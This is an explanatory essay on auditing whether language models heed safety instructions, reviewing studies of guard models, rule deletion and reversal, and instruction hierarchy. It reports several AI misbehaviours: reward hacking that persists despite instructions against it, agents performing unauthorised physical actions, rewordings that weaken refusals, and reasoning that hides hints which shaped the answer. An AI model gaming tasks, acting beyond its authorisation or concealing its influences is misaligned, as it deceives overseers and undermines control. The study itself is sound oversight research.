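If redundancy explains a null result, safety instructions should have larger effects on requests that the model handles badly by default. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) studied harmful aims that a model has to infer from a long document. Models avoided helping with these aims much less reliably than when the same aims were stated outright. The researchers then added a system prompt asking the model to consider whether the combined information could cause harm.

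| Model | Safe responses by default | With the safety prompt | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% | 97% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 76% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 99% | 3.3 |

The prompt looks more than twice as effective for GPT-4.1 as for GPT-5.2 when measured in percentage points. Our conversion of the published percentages to log-odds shows similar gains, with GPT-5.2's the largest. The additive toy model predicts this pattern when an instruction of roughly constant strength is added to defaults of different strengths.

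When the same aims were stated outright, GPT-5.2 responded safely in every case without the extra prompt, so adding it could not have shown any improvement. The same model responded strongly to the prompt when the aims had to be inferred. Fu and colleagues didn't report results with the prompt for stated aims, so the contrast is between a measured effect on inferred aims and a ceiling on stated ones.

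The prompt raised refusals of harmless but sensitive questions from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2. For GPT-4.1 they fell slightly, from 3.3% to 1.7%, so its large gain in safety can't come simply from refusing more of everything.

Developers report similar effects in their own products. In June 2026, Anthropic found that its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and needed improvement in some areas of child safety. It wrote that updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with these problems. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved how it handled both single harmful requests and harmful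 requests spread over a conversation.

These reports are good evidence that recent Claude models heed some safety instructions. They tell us less about safety instructions in general, because a developer that finds a weakness will write instructions to fix it and keep the ones that work. An instruction added as a precaution, rather than to fix a known failure, is more likely to be redundant.

### Instructions against reward hacking

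Reward hacking is a harder test because the instruction opposes something the model often does by default. A model hacks its reward when it gets a passing score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in games under three sets of instructions. The first gave only the rules, the second told the model to follow them strictly, and the third explicitly forbade hacking. Every model hacked less under each successive set, but none stopped completely.

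*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) used a short system prompt that defined reward hacking and told the agent to leave a task unfinished if it couldn't complete it honestly. Hacking fell in most of the eight models, but six of the eight still hacked sometimes. The prompt also made two Gemini models exchange 29% and 40% more messages per task. The paper suggests that the instruction led these models to deliberate more without giving them a constructive alternative.

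Anthropic tests its models on impossible tasks with and without an instruction against hacking. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

| Model | Task | Without the instruction | With it | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Coding | 37.5% | 20.0% | −0.88 |
| Mythos Preview | Computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% | −1.36 |
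| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% | −0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% | +0.38 |

Mythos Preview's hacking rate fell 9.5 points in computer use and 17.5 points in coding, but the computer-use fall is larger in log-odds. Opus 4.6 hacked more often in computer use when instructed not to. That could be chance, as could some of the improvements. All the coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts each. If so, even the fall from 37.5% to 20.0% would not be statistically significant.

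A null result would be easier to interpret here than it was for the auditor's refusal line. Opus 4.6 hacked in 45% of the coding attempts by default, so the instruction had plenty of room to reduce the rate. If a larger test found no reduction, neither redundancy nor irrelevance could explain it, and the model would most likely be ignoring the instruction on these tasks.

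## What happens when a rule is removed or reversed?

An auditor who wants to know whether a model follows a rule needs cases where the rule requires something the model wouldn't do by default. Such cases are easy to produce with guard models, which judge whether a conversation, an image or a record of an AI agent's actions is allowed. Older guards learned a fixed list of harms in training. Many newer ones also read a written policy, so a bank and a school can use the same guard with different rules.

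For these newer guards, the correct verdict depends on the policy as well as the material. Suppose a policy forbids discussing competitors' prices and a chatbot discusses them. The correct verdict is "unsafe". If someone deletes that rule and no other rule applies, the correct verdict for the same conversation becomes "safe". A guard that relies on its trained idea of harm will give the same verdict both times. Deleting the auditor's refusal line doesn't change what is correct in this way, because refusing requests of type X is still acceptable without it.

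### Deleting only the broken rule

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested three models after withholding the whole policy, and again after removing only the rules that the material broke. Their scores with the full policy included match those they report for a modified version of DynaBench, a set of conversations that come with an average of 13.8 rules each.

The table gives the results. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a guard catches most violations without raising many false alarms.

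| Model | F1 with full policy | F1 with no policy | Verdicts that flipped to "safe" without the broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | Under 6 | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning in writing first | 55.1 | Under 6 | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B, trained to apply written policies | 56.6 | Under 6 | 36% |

With no policy, the models called almost everything safe. But when DynaGuard-8B had a policy that lacked only the relevant rule, about two-thirds of its verdicts stayed the same. Its default verdict therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, and a list of unrelated rules seems to be enough to make it flag material that looks bad. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training weakened the model's ability to reason about policies, but they tested only one specialised guard this way.

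The percentages are reported without the number of cases. They make more sense as shares of the violations that each model flagged with the full policy than as shares of all violations. They can't be the latter, because Qwen3-4B's accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged only about a fifth of all violations, and only those verdicts could flip to "safe". The flagged violations would number roughly 40 for Qwen3-4B and 100 to 120 for each of the other models, so Qwen3-4B's 64% would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

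Some verdicts also change for no good reason. When Li and colleagues shuffled the order of the rules on another dataset, the three models gave the same verdict only 80%, 89% and 87% of the time.

### Crossing two rules with two cases

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) audited a wider range of detectors, including LPG-4B, the guard that Li and colleagues had built to fix this problem. They first deleted the rules from an existing benchmark of regulatory cases. Their own detector, which reads a language model's activations, had an AUROC of 0.952 with the rule and 0.955 without it. Deleting the case description instead lowered the AUROC to 0.563.

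This null result could be due to redundancy. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.931 without seeing the rule, so most of the answers could be predicted from the wording of the cases. A detector therefore didn't need the rule for most cases, whether or not it was able to use it.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote 200 sets of cases that required the rule. Each set combines two rules with two situations. In one set, both rules allow a bank to carry out simplified checks on dormant accounts below a certain balance, but the second rule swaps the first rule's limits for retail and institutional accounts.

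| Rule | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of $1,000 for retail and $5,000 for institutional | Violation | Compliant |
| Limits of $5,000 for retail and $1,000 for institutional | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each situation appears once with each answer, so neither alone predicts the answer. The word-frequency classifier scored exactly at chance. LPG-4B got all four answers right in 1% of the sets, while random guessing would do so in 6.25%.

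For the deletion test, the researchers took 200 violations from these sets and gave LPG-4B each one with the rule it broke and four rules from unrelated fields. The model flagged 182. They then changed the policy and counted how many of the 182 verdicts became "safe".

| Change to the policy | Correct verdict | Verdicts that became "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the broken rule, keep the other four | Safe | 44.5% |
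| Delete all the rules | Safe | 44.5% |
| Replace the broken rule with its permissive counterpart | Safe | 7.1% |
| Keep the broken rule, add more irrelevant ones | Unsafe | 2.7% |

Deleting the rule changed 81 verdicts (44.5%), which suggests that the rule mattered in those cases. Replacing it with one that allowed the same conduct changed only 13 (7.1%). So in at least 68 of the 81 cases, the guard flagged the conduct when a rule on the subject was present, even one that permitted it, but not when the rule was deleted. An auditor who only deleted the rule would have overestimated how closely the guard follows it.

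Even the 7.1% may be mostly noise, since shuffling the rules changed 7.5% of the guard's verdicts.

Sadhu and colleagues call this failure "rule blindness", though the difficulty of the task could explain part of it. The permissive counterpart contains the same words with two numbers swapped, so the guard has to identify the type of account, find its limit and compare that with the balance. LPG-4B has only ten short internal steps to do this before it gives a verdict. A general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B, got none of the sets entirely right when it had to answer in a single token, but got 74.4% right on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason in writing. The comparison used one prompt and one sample, but it shows that the problems are solvable. A guard that can't apply a rule in the steps available needs a different remedy from one that never uses the rule, but neither lets an operator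 control its verdicts by editing the policy.

### What does citing the right rule prove?

When LPG-4B finds a violation, it writes a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". It cited the correct position in the list of rules 91–95% of the time, including after the researchers shuffled them. A compliance officer reading these verdicts would probably conclude that LPG-4B had applied the rule it named.

The citations are good evidence that the guard read at least part of the rule, but not that it compared $2,500 with the limit. Sadhu and colleagues measured citation accuracy only when the broken rule was in the list, and the four original companion rules came from other fields. A guard could therefore cite the right rule by matching subjects, for example by picking the only rule about bank accounts.

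The guard writes "unsafe" before the rule's number, so the written citation can't have guided the verdict. When the permissive counterpart replaced the broken rule, 169 of the 182 verdicts stayed "unsafe". The output format requires a rule number after "unsafe", so the guard presumably named a rule as broken each time, even though the case broke none. Similarly, citations in retrieval systems can correctly support an answer the model already had.

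### Scoring both sides of a reversal

A guard that labels everything unsafe catches every violation, so a test has to score the original and reversed cases together to detect this failure. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for images. Its benchmark pairs 265 images with 2,000 policy prompts, and all but three of the images are acceptable under some policies but not others. For example, a medical education policy might allow a nude image that a family website's policy would block.

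Three AI models described what each image contained, and the majority answer became the recorded description. Fixed rules then labeled that content as allowed or not allowed under each policy. An image's description stays the same across policies, so if its label changes between two policies, the policy must be the cause.

The Policy Shift Score uses pairs of prompts with the same image, the same type of risk and opposite correct answers. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both answers right. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0, and one that guessed at random would score about 25%.

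GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised image guard, had a Policy Shift Score of 3.2%. A score so far below random guessing means that the guard nearly always gave the same answer to both halves of a pair. The best general-purpose model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, scored 50.6%. GuardReasoner-VL-3B's F1 was 59.2, whereas a guard that always answered "unsafe" would get about 67 on a test where half the cases are violations.

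Training can improve guards' performance. Song and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on matched pairs, penalizing it when it didn't rate an image as more clearly unsafe under the policy that blocked it. The model scored 72.1%. Without the penalty, training on the same kind of examples lowered its average F1 from 76.9 to 59.2, so the improvement came from comparing the two policies, not just from seeing more examples. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) also trained guards on records of agents' actions whose correct verdict changes with the policy. Their largest guard reached 89.5% accuracy on their own test set and 76.8% on DynaBench, though they didn't separately measure how much the changed policies contributed.

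### How much would change anyway?

Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a reversal test needs a baseline in which nothing changes. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for language models that grade other models' writing with a rubric, such as a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The researchers reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent, and kept the descriptions the same. A judge that follows the rubric should change the number but not the grade. To compare the grades, the researchers converted each reversed score s to 6 − s.

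They also ran the original rubric twice. The measure of interest is

agreement between two identical runs − agreement between the original and reversed rubrics.

On a set of news summaries, reversing the grading scale lowered Gemma-4-31B's agreement with its own earlier grades by about 17 points and GPT-5.4's by about 4. Gemma gave the same grade 97.7% of the time when nothing changed and 80.8% of the time after the reversal, while GPT-5.4 went from 86.2% to 81.9%. The two models look equally reliable if only the rates after the reversal are compared.

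Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal produced more disagreement than repetition in 34 of 35 combinations. In 25 of them, the excess was clearly above the researchers' two-point tolerance.

This doesn't mean the judges ignored the rubric. A judge that kept giving the old numbers would agree with itself only at the middle of the scale. A ten-point scale has no middle number, so that judge's agreement would be zero, but Gemma's was 62%. Most of Gemma's grades followed the new numbering, and some of the rest may have been only a point off, since the measure requires exact agreement.

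### Reversing an ordinary instruction

The same approach works on instructions that seem too obvious to need testing. "Choose the correct answer" is redundant for a model that answers quiz questions correctly anyway, so deleting it would show almost nothing. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) reversed instructions like this, asking models to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem.

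Their failure rate is the share of questions on which a model still gave the normal answer under the unusual instruction. It counts only questions the model answered correctly under the normal instruction, which excludes those it couldn't solve. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. On a set of reading comprehension questions, the smallest model failed 95.7% of the time and the largest 4.2%. On two sets of science questions, the rate fell from 79.8% to 0.5% and from 70.6% to 1.4%.

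Both models would look much the same if someone deleted "choose the correct answer", but reversing the instruction shows how they differ. Larger models didn't always do better. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the ordinary answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter one. The instruction's wording mattered most for the middle-sized models, so testing only one phrasing could mislead an auditor.

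In a real prompt, the second source of an instruction is often another message. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow the system prompt when a lower-ranking message conflicts with it. In one task, the model receives a system prompt to list the verbs in a text and a user message to give a Spanish translation. The benchmark has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, with three settings: all instructions in one user message, in separate messages that agree, or in separate messages that conflict.

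| Model | One message | Messages agree | Messages conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the pattern is still useful. Qwen-2 and Mistral Large scored almost the same when the messages agreed and 18 points apart when they conflicted. As with the major's and the sergeant's orders, only a conflict shows which message takes priority.

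A model can score low under conflict without ignoring the system prompt, because Zhang and colleagues also count it as a failure if the model carries out both instructions or asks which one to follow. A model that carried out both would have acted on the system prompt but not given it priority.

### A rule ignored where it was needed

In all these tests, researchers created the difference between the rule and the model's default, but sometimes the default is already wrong. In *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that were supposed to trigger a physical action only when a record of the current situation authorised it. With no rule in place, six model configurations carried out 627 of 720 requests (87%) that the record didn't authorise.

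Adding a one-line rule changed little, and the rate rose slightly to 91%. This is partly because the rule was often irrelevant. It required the agent to confirm one condition, but in 36 of the 60 test situations the problem was something else, so even a perfectly obedient agent could have acted. Redundancy can't explain the result, since the models acted by default.

The full written policy avoided this problem because it listed every condition and required the agent to check the record first. The agents still carried out 183 of the 720 requests. In 177 of those cases, the agent had already read the entry that should have stopped it.

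One of the six models accounts for most of these failures. It acted wrongly in 55 of 120 cases with no rule and in 106 of 120 with the full policy. The policy covered the cases the model got wrong by default, but it didn't reduce the number of wrongful actions. This is the closest these studies come to an example of a model ignoring a rule that wasn't redundant.

The other five models seem to have applied the policy loosely rather than ignored it. Their wrongful actions fell from 95% of cases with no rule to 13% with the policy, and they made mistakes more often when the recorded value was close to an acceptable one. Whether they count as following the policy depends on how precise the rule needs to be.

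### When a model shouldn't follow the opposite rule

Reversing a rule is a fair test when a good model would obey either version, as with bank limits, rubrics and quiz answers. A guard can also judge harmful material by a permissive policy without producing any.

For many safety rules, unchanged behavior after a reversal doesn't show that the model ignores the rule. Suppose an auditor replaces "refuse requests of type X" with "comply with requests of type X" and the model still refuses. The model may be ignoring both instructions. But if the requests are dangerous, a well-trained model should refuse whatever the system prompt says. It could read both instructions, become more cautious because of the first, and reject the second.

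The additive toy model shows why the auditor can't tell these cases apart. Suppose the original line adds 4 to the log-odds of refusal. The reversed line subtracts 4 in a model that follows both versions, and has no effect in a model that follows only restrictions. The table gives refusal rates for a strong default of 4 and a weak one of −2.

| How the model treats the line | Original line, strong default | Reversed line, strong default | Original line, weak default |
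|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys both versions | 99.97% | 50% | 88.1% |
| Obeys only the restriction | 99.97% | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| Ignores both versions | 98.2% | 98.2% | 11.9% |

Reversing the line identifies the model that follows both versions, which is the least safe of the three if the requests are dangerous. It can't distinguish the model that follows the line only when it adds restrictions from the one that ignores it, because both refuse 98.2% of the time. These two differ clearly in the last column, where the default is weak and the line is an instruction to be more cautious.

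If a model follows the reversed line, that line must be affecting its output. The original line may still have less influence, since a model might respond more readily to permission than to prohibition.

This asymmetry doesn't explain LPG-4B's failure, because its rules covered account balances and similar limits, where there is no obvious moral reason to keep calling a permitted case unsafe. It could explain some failures on PolicyShiftBench, Song and colleagues' image benchmark, if models tend to reject certain images under any policy. But Song and colleagues found that many models did better on nudity and violence than on subjects such as privacy and brand safety, which would be unexpected if that tendency were the main problem.

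### When another rule covers the same case

Deleting a rule changes the correct verdict only if nothing else in the policy forbids the conduct. On PolicyShiftBench, each prompt contains seven policies, and an image is unsafe if any one of them blocks it. If an image shows both a weapon and someone's home address, the verdict is overdetermined because the weapons policy and the privacy policy each block it. A guard that still labels the image "unsafe" after the weapons policy is removed is therefore correct.

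Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing every rule that the labels marked as broken. That works only if the labels are complete, and their policies contained up to 91 rules. A broad rule against illegal activity might cover a conversation that the labels listed only under fraud. Some of the verdicts that DynaGuard-8B didn't change could therefore be correct.

Overlap is a less likely explanation for LPG-4B's results, because the four remaining rules came from unrelated fields and deleting them too produced the same 44.5%.

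Deleting a policy also shortens the prompt, which can itself affect the result. On DynaBench, Sadhu and colleagues found that the guard model LPG-4B separated violations from acceptable conversations better with no policy (an AUROC of 0.913) than with the correct one (0.681). They attribute this mostly to the guard's limit of 1,024 tokens, since a long policy pushes out part of the conversation the guard is supposed to judge. Replacing the policy with one written for an unrelated case gave 0.687. Because this replacement keeps a policy in the prompt, it is better evidence than deletion that the guard made little use of the rules' content.

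## How can an audit tell a redundant instruction from an ignored one?

Reversing a safety instruction is often not a fair test of whether a model follows it. An auditor can still test this with requests that the model would accept without the instruction.

### Crossing the instruction with the default

The auditor can run an experiment that varies two factors. The instruction "refuse requests of type X" can be absent, present or reversed, and the model's default on a request can match the instruction, be neutral, or conflict with it. The auditor's original test covered only two of these nine conditions, because it compared the instruction absent with the instruction present only where the default matched.

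The table gives illustrative refusal rates from the toy models. The default log-odds of refusal are 4, 0 and −4. In the additive model, a heeded instruction adds 4 and its reversal subtracts 4. In the either-is-enough model, the log-odds are 4 whenever the instruction is present.

| Instruction | Default agrees | Default neutral | Default disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 98.2% | 50% | 1.8% |
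| Present and heeded (additive) | 99.97% | 98.2% | 50% |
| Present and heeded (either is enough) | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Present but ignored | 98.2% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Present but irrelevant | 98.2% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Reversed and heeded (additive) | 50% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Reversed but ignored or irrelevant | 98.2% | 50% | 1.8% |

When a model's default behavior already matches an instruction to refuse, the instruction barely raises the refusal rate, even if the model follows it. An audit can therefore test the instruction on requests where the default is neutral. There, the instruction raises the refusal rate by 48 points if the model follows it and has no effect if the model ignores it. Fifteen requests per condition would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart.

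An auditor can also tell a heeded instruction from an ignored one by testing requests where the model's default conflicts with the instruction. These tests show whether the instruction adds to the default or replaces it. But if refusals stay low, the default may have outweighed the instruction. The auditor should therefore start with requests where the default is neutral and can't outweigh the instruction.

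No condition in the table separates an ignored instruction from an irrelevant one, and collecting more responses wouldn't help. Someone has to check that the rule covers each request, preferably before seeing the results. The auditor should also run some requests that the rule doesn't cover, to check whether the model has become more cautious in general.

The Halpern–Pearl definition uses a hypothetical contingency in which the default doesn't support refusing. Testing with a weaker default makes that contingency real. An auditor can create or approximate it in several ways, but each also changes something else.

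### Requests that the default leaves open

The least invasive way is to look for requests of type X on which the model is undecided. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, sent four models 450 harmful requests and thousands of reworded versions, using a system prompt with no safety policy.

| Model | Refused, original wording | Refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 94% | 75% |
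| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56% | 19% |

A model that refuses 56% of requests leaves plenty of room for an instruction to raise refusals. But it might always refuse some requests and never refuse the rest, so the auditor has to measure the default on each request separately. Asking the model about its policy is a poor substitute. Llama-3.3-70B claimed to refuse everything in 36 of the 45 categories of harm, but its behaviour matched those claims only 21% of the time on average.

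Rewording a request can also weaken the instruction's effect. A model that no longer recognises the request as type X may apply neither its trained disposition nor the written rule, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it ignores the rule. Some of the drop in Mittal's figures may also come from scoring. The classifier counted a substantial answer as compliance if it contained none of 48 refusal phrases, so it could miss an unusually worded refusal.

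The way the auditor selects requests can bias the comparison. Suppose the auditor runs each request ten times without the line and keeps those that the model refused about half the time. Some of these will be requests that the model usually refuses but happened to answer more often in those ten runs. Their refusal rate would rise in a second set of runs even if nothing had changed. The auditor therefore needs fresh runs without the line for comparison, not the runs used to select the requests.

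The Halpern–Pearl definition involves setting the default by intervention. Here the auditor instead finds cases where the default is already weak, and those cases may be unusual in other ways.

The auditor can also add the line in cases where the model otherwise reliably complies. Fu and colleagues' safety prompt passed this kind of test with GPT-4.1. Because the model doesn't refuse by default in these cases, the plain but-for test works without a contingency. If the model starts refusing, the line is enough to produce refusals there. It might still contribute nothing to the refusals in the original test. The auditor should leave the rest of the deployed prompt in place, since other lines in it might override the one being tested.

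### Can harmless rules stand in for safety rules?

Outside auditors can't send some requests. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) turned published policies into tests for language models. They withheld 88 of the 489 rules that a model could obey or break in a single response, because testing them would have meant asking for content that AI providers prohibit.

An arbitrary rule avoids the problem. No model puts the word "kiwi" in every answer by default, so if one does when told to, the rule caused it. The rule must also be easy to follow. On one set of arithmetic problems, Farajidizaji and Raina's smallest model gave the right answer only 8.7% of the time under the ordinary instruction, so its failure to give that answer under a different instruction would reveal little about whether it was obeying.

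Training results suggest a connection between following such rules and following safety rules. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini on simple rules that a short program could check, such as including a certain word or writing valid JSON, a data format. A second model wrote messages designed to make it break them. With a safety policy in the system prompt, GPT-5-Mini's rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% before the training to 0.7% after it, and the model remained about as helpful. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) also found that training on conflicting instructions improved results on safety tests, although the training data contained no safety examples. The paper does not establish how much of the improvement came from refusing too much.

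These results show that training on simple rules can improve how models follow safety rules. An auditor instead needs a finished model's score on simple rules to predict its behaviour under a safety rule. Some of Guo and colleagues' tasks were also not arbitrary, as they concerned passwords, personal data or swearing. The benefit was uneven, too. On one internal test, the model became better at prioritising the system prompt over a user's conflicting message (from 84% to 95%) but not over a developer's (86% both times).

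Zhang and colleagues' benchmark tested the same models on formatting rules and on guarding a password-protected system, which allows a rough check of whether one score predicts the other. Six of the models from 2024 have detailed scores under conflicting instructions. Claude 3 Sonnet had the lowest score on single-turn formatting rules (10.8) but the third highest for refusing users who tried to talk their way past the password (46.6). Across the six models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.49, which is too weak to establish a link with so few models.

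Safety training may also make a model less responsive to what its prompt contains. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026), 12 models answered multiple-choice safety dilemmas, then saw the same dilemmas with an added fact that made the usual safe action harmful. Models that had chosen the safe action kept it 32.4% of the time. On commonsense questions with similar changes, they kept the old answer 15.1% of the time. All 12 models kept their old answers more often on the safety dilemmas. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause, since three of the models correctly predicted the harm in 271 of 320 cases where they kept the harmful action.

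These were facts rather than rules, and they conflicted with the trained behaviour, whereas a refusal line is consistent with it. The result is therefore a warning mainly about reversed safety rules.

An arbitrary rule replaces both the instruction and the default, so it provides evidence only by analogy about whether the original line would work if the default were absent. A model that follows hundreds of harmless refusal rules, such as "refuse questions about gardening", can clearly refuse because of a line in the prompt. If it follows none of them, there is good reason to worry that it ignores the safety line too.

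### Removing the disposition from the model

With access to the weights, an auditor can keep the requests the same and change the model's default directly. One option is to use a base model, which has had the main phase of training but not the later training to follow instructions and refuse requests. Another is to fine-tune the finished model until it stops refusing. Developers already make such models; Guo and colleagues, for example, built an attacker from a version of GPT-5 fine-tuned to remove its safety guardrails. If the refusal line makes such a model refuse, the line can produce refusals without the trained disposition.

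Testing the instruction on a model that lacks the default behavior comes closest to setting P to zero in R = I OR P, where R is refusal, I is the instruction and P is the default. But the test requires the model to respond to instructions as the original does, and different training may change that too. A base model may treat the system prompt as text to continue, and a model fine-tuned to answer everything may have learned to disregard instructions to refuse. In either case, the original model might follow an instruction that the altered model ignores.

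A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one. Training a model not to refuse should make it less likely to obey a refusal line, so a line that still works in the altered model probably worked in the original too, though possibly through a different mechanism. Activation patching could help test whether the line acts through the same components in both models. Before relying on a negative result, the auditor should check that the altered model follows unrelated instructions as well as the original does.

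Reading a model's internal representations avoids retraining, but it doesn't create a contingency, because it changes nothing in the model. It can show that the model encodes the line, but the model might encode a redundant line and an ignored one equally well.

Steering, which changes activations while the model runs, comes closer to telling the two apart. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's hidden states at reasoning steps that affected its answer with those at steps that didn't. Adding the difference to a step the model had been ignoring could make the model follow it, including any error in it. Subtracting the difference could make the model ignore a misleading step and get the answer right. The second result is more convincing, because damaging a model would rarely correct its mistakes. A similar difference might exist for instructions, but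 steering a model into using an instruction would show only that it could use it, not that it normally does.

### How many requests are enough?

Weakening the default also makes an instruction's effect much easier to detect. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of requests needed in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the violation rates without and with the instruction. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If an instruction halves violations from 0.2% to 0.1%, the expression in square brackets is 0.002995 and the denominator is 0.000001, so the auditor needs about 23,500 requests in each condition.

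Halving a rate of 0.2% changes the log-odds by about 0.69. If the instruction shifted the log-odds by the same amount on requests the model refuses 50% of the time by default, it would raise refusals to 67%, and about 130 requests per condition would be enough to detect the increase.

The auditor's original test was unlikely to detect any effect of the line. Even if the line had prevented every failure, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would have found a significant difference only about 15% of the time with a default failure rate of 1.8% and 200 requests in each condition.

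A run with no violations also can't show that the true violation rate is zero. If the rate is p, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero violations in n requests therefore bound the rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 200 refusals out of 200, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a violation.

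Those requests have to be independent, so for most audits new requests are more useful than repeats. Sending 100 requests 30 times each also produces 3,000 responses, but a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. If responses to the same request have a correlation of just 0.1, the 3,000 responses carry about as much information as 770 independent ones.

Log-odds help in comparing results across defaults, because in the additive model an instruction changes them by the same amount everywhere. But near the ceiling they become very noisy. The standard error of an estimated change in log-odds is approximately

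√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d),

where a and b are the numbers of refusals and failures without the instruction, and c and d are the numbers with it. A single tiny count dominates the sum, and a count of zero makes it infinite. A common remedy is to add one half to every count. The table applies this to the results that one would expect from 600 requests per condition when the true change is 4.

| Default log-odds | Refusals without the line | Refusals with the line | Estimated change | 95% interval |
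|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 589 | 600 | 3.2 | 0.3 to 6.0 |
| 0 | 300 | 589 | 3.9 | 3.3 to 4.5 |
| −2 | 72 | 528 | 4.0 | 3.6 to 4.3 |

With the strong default, the auditor can tell that the line has an effect, but not whether it is small or very large. The estimate is most precise when neither condition's rate is close to 0% or 100%. An auditor who can read the model's probabilities directly avoids this sampling noise, though only for the requests tested.

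### Can written reasoning settle it?

The auditor could also look for the refusal line in the model's written reasoning. If it is cited there, the line would seem to have mattered; otherwise, the model would seem to have refused for other reasons.

Researchers have planted hints in multiple-choice questions to test how well a model's written reasoning reports such influences. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, by Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

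Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option B. A run counted only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 of the 29,880 runs with a written hint. Depending on the model, between 39.7% and 89.9% of the responses in those runs acknowledged the hint.

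This way of counting leaves out overdetermined cases by design. If the model would have chosen B anyway and the hint also favours B, the answer doesn't change and the run isn't scored. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, excluded these cases from their own version by drawing the hinted answer only from options the model hadn't chosen. Such experiments therefore cover only cases where the model's default answer disagrees with the hint, so they can't show how often a model mentions a hint it didn't need.

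The rates also depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's study, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement could explain the difference. Even on the same responses, two ways of classifying the reasoning gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

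In *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 92% of a set of mathematics problems without help, so a correct hint was usually redundant. When a hint simply stated the correct answer, models often acknowledged it less than 10% of the time.

But they mentioned the hints they needed just as rarely. On harder competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 17.5% to 47.9% when the prompt included a professor's correct answer, but its reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 4.2% of responses. Most of the gain must have come from responses that didn't mention it. When the hint was an arithmetic expression that the model had to work out, more than 80% of responses acknowledged it on two of the easier sets. So how often a model mentions a hint seems to depend on the hint's form as well as on whether the model needs it.

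Whether a model mentions a safety line is therefore weak evidence of whether the line had any influence. The guard model LPG-4B's rule citations showed this for lines that are mentioned.

### Deleting a thought that comes back

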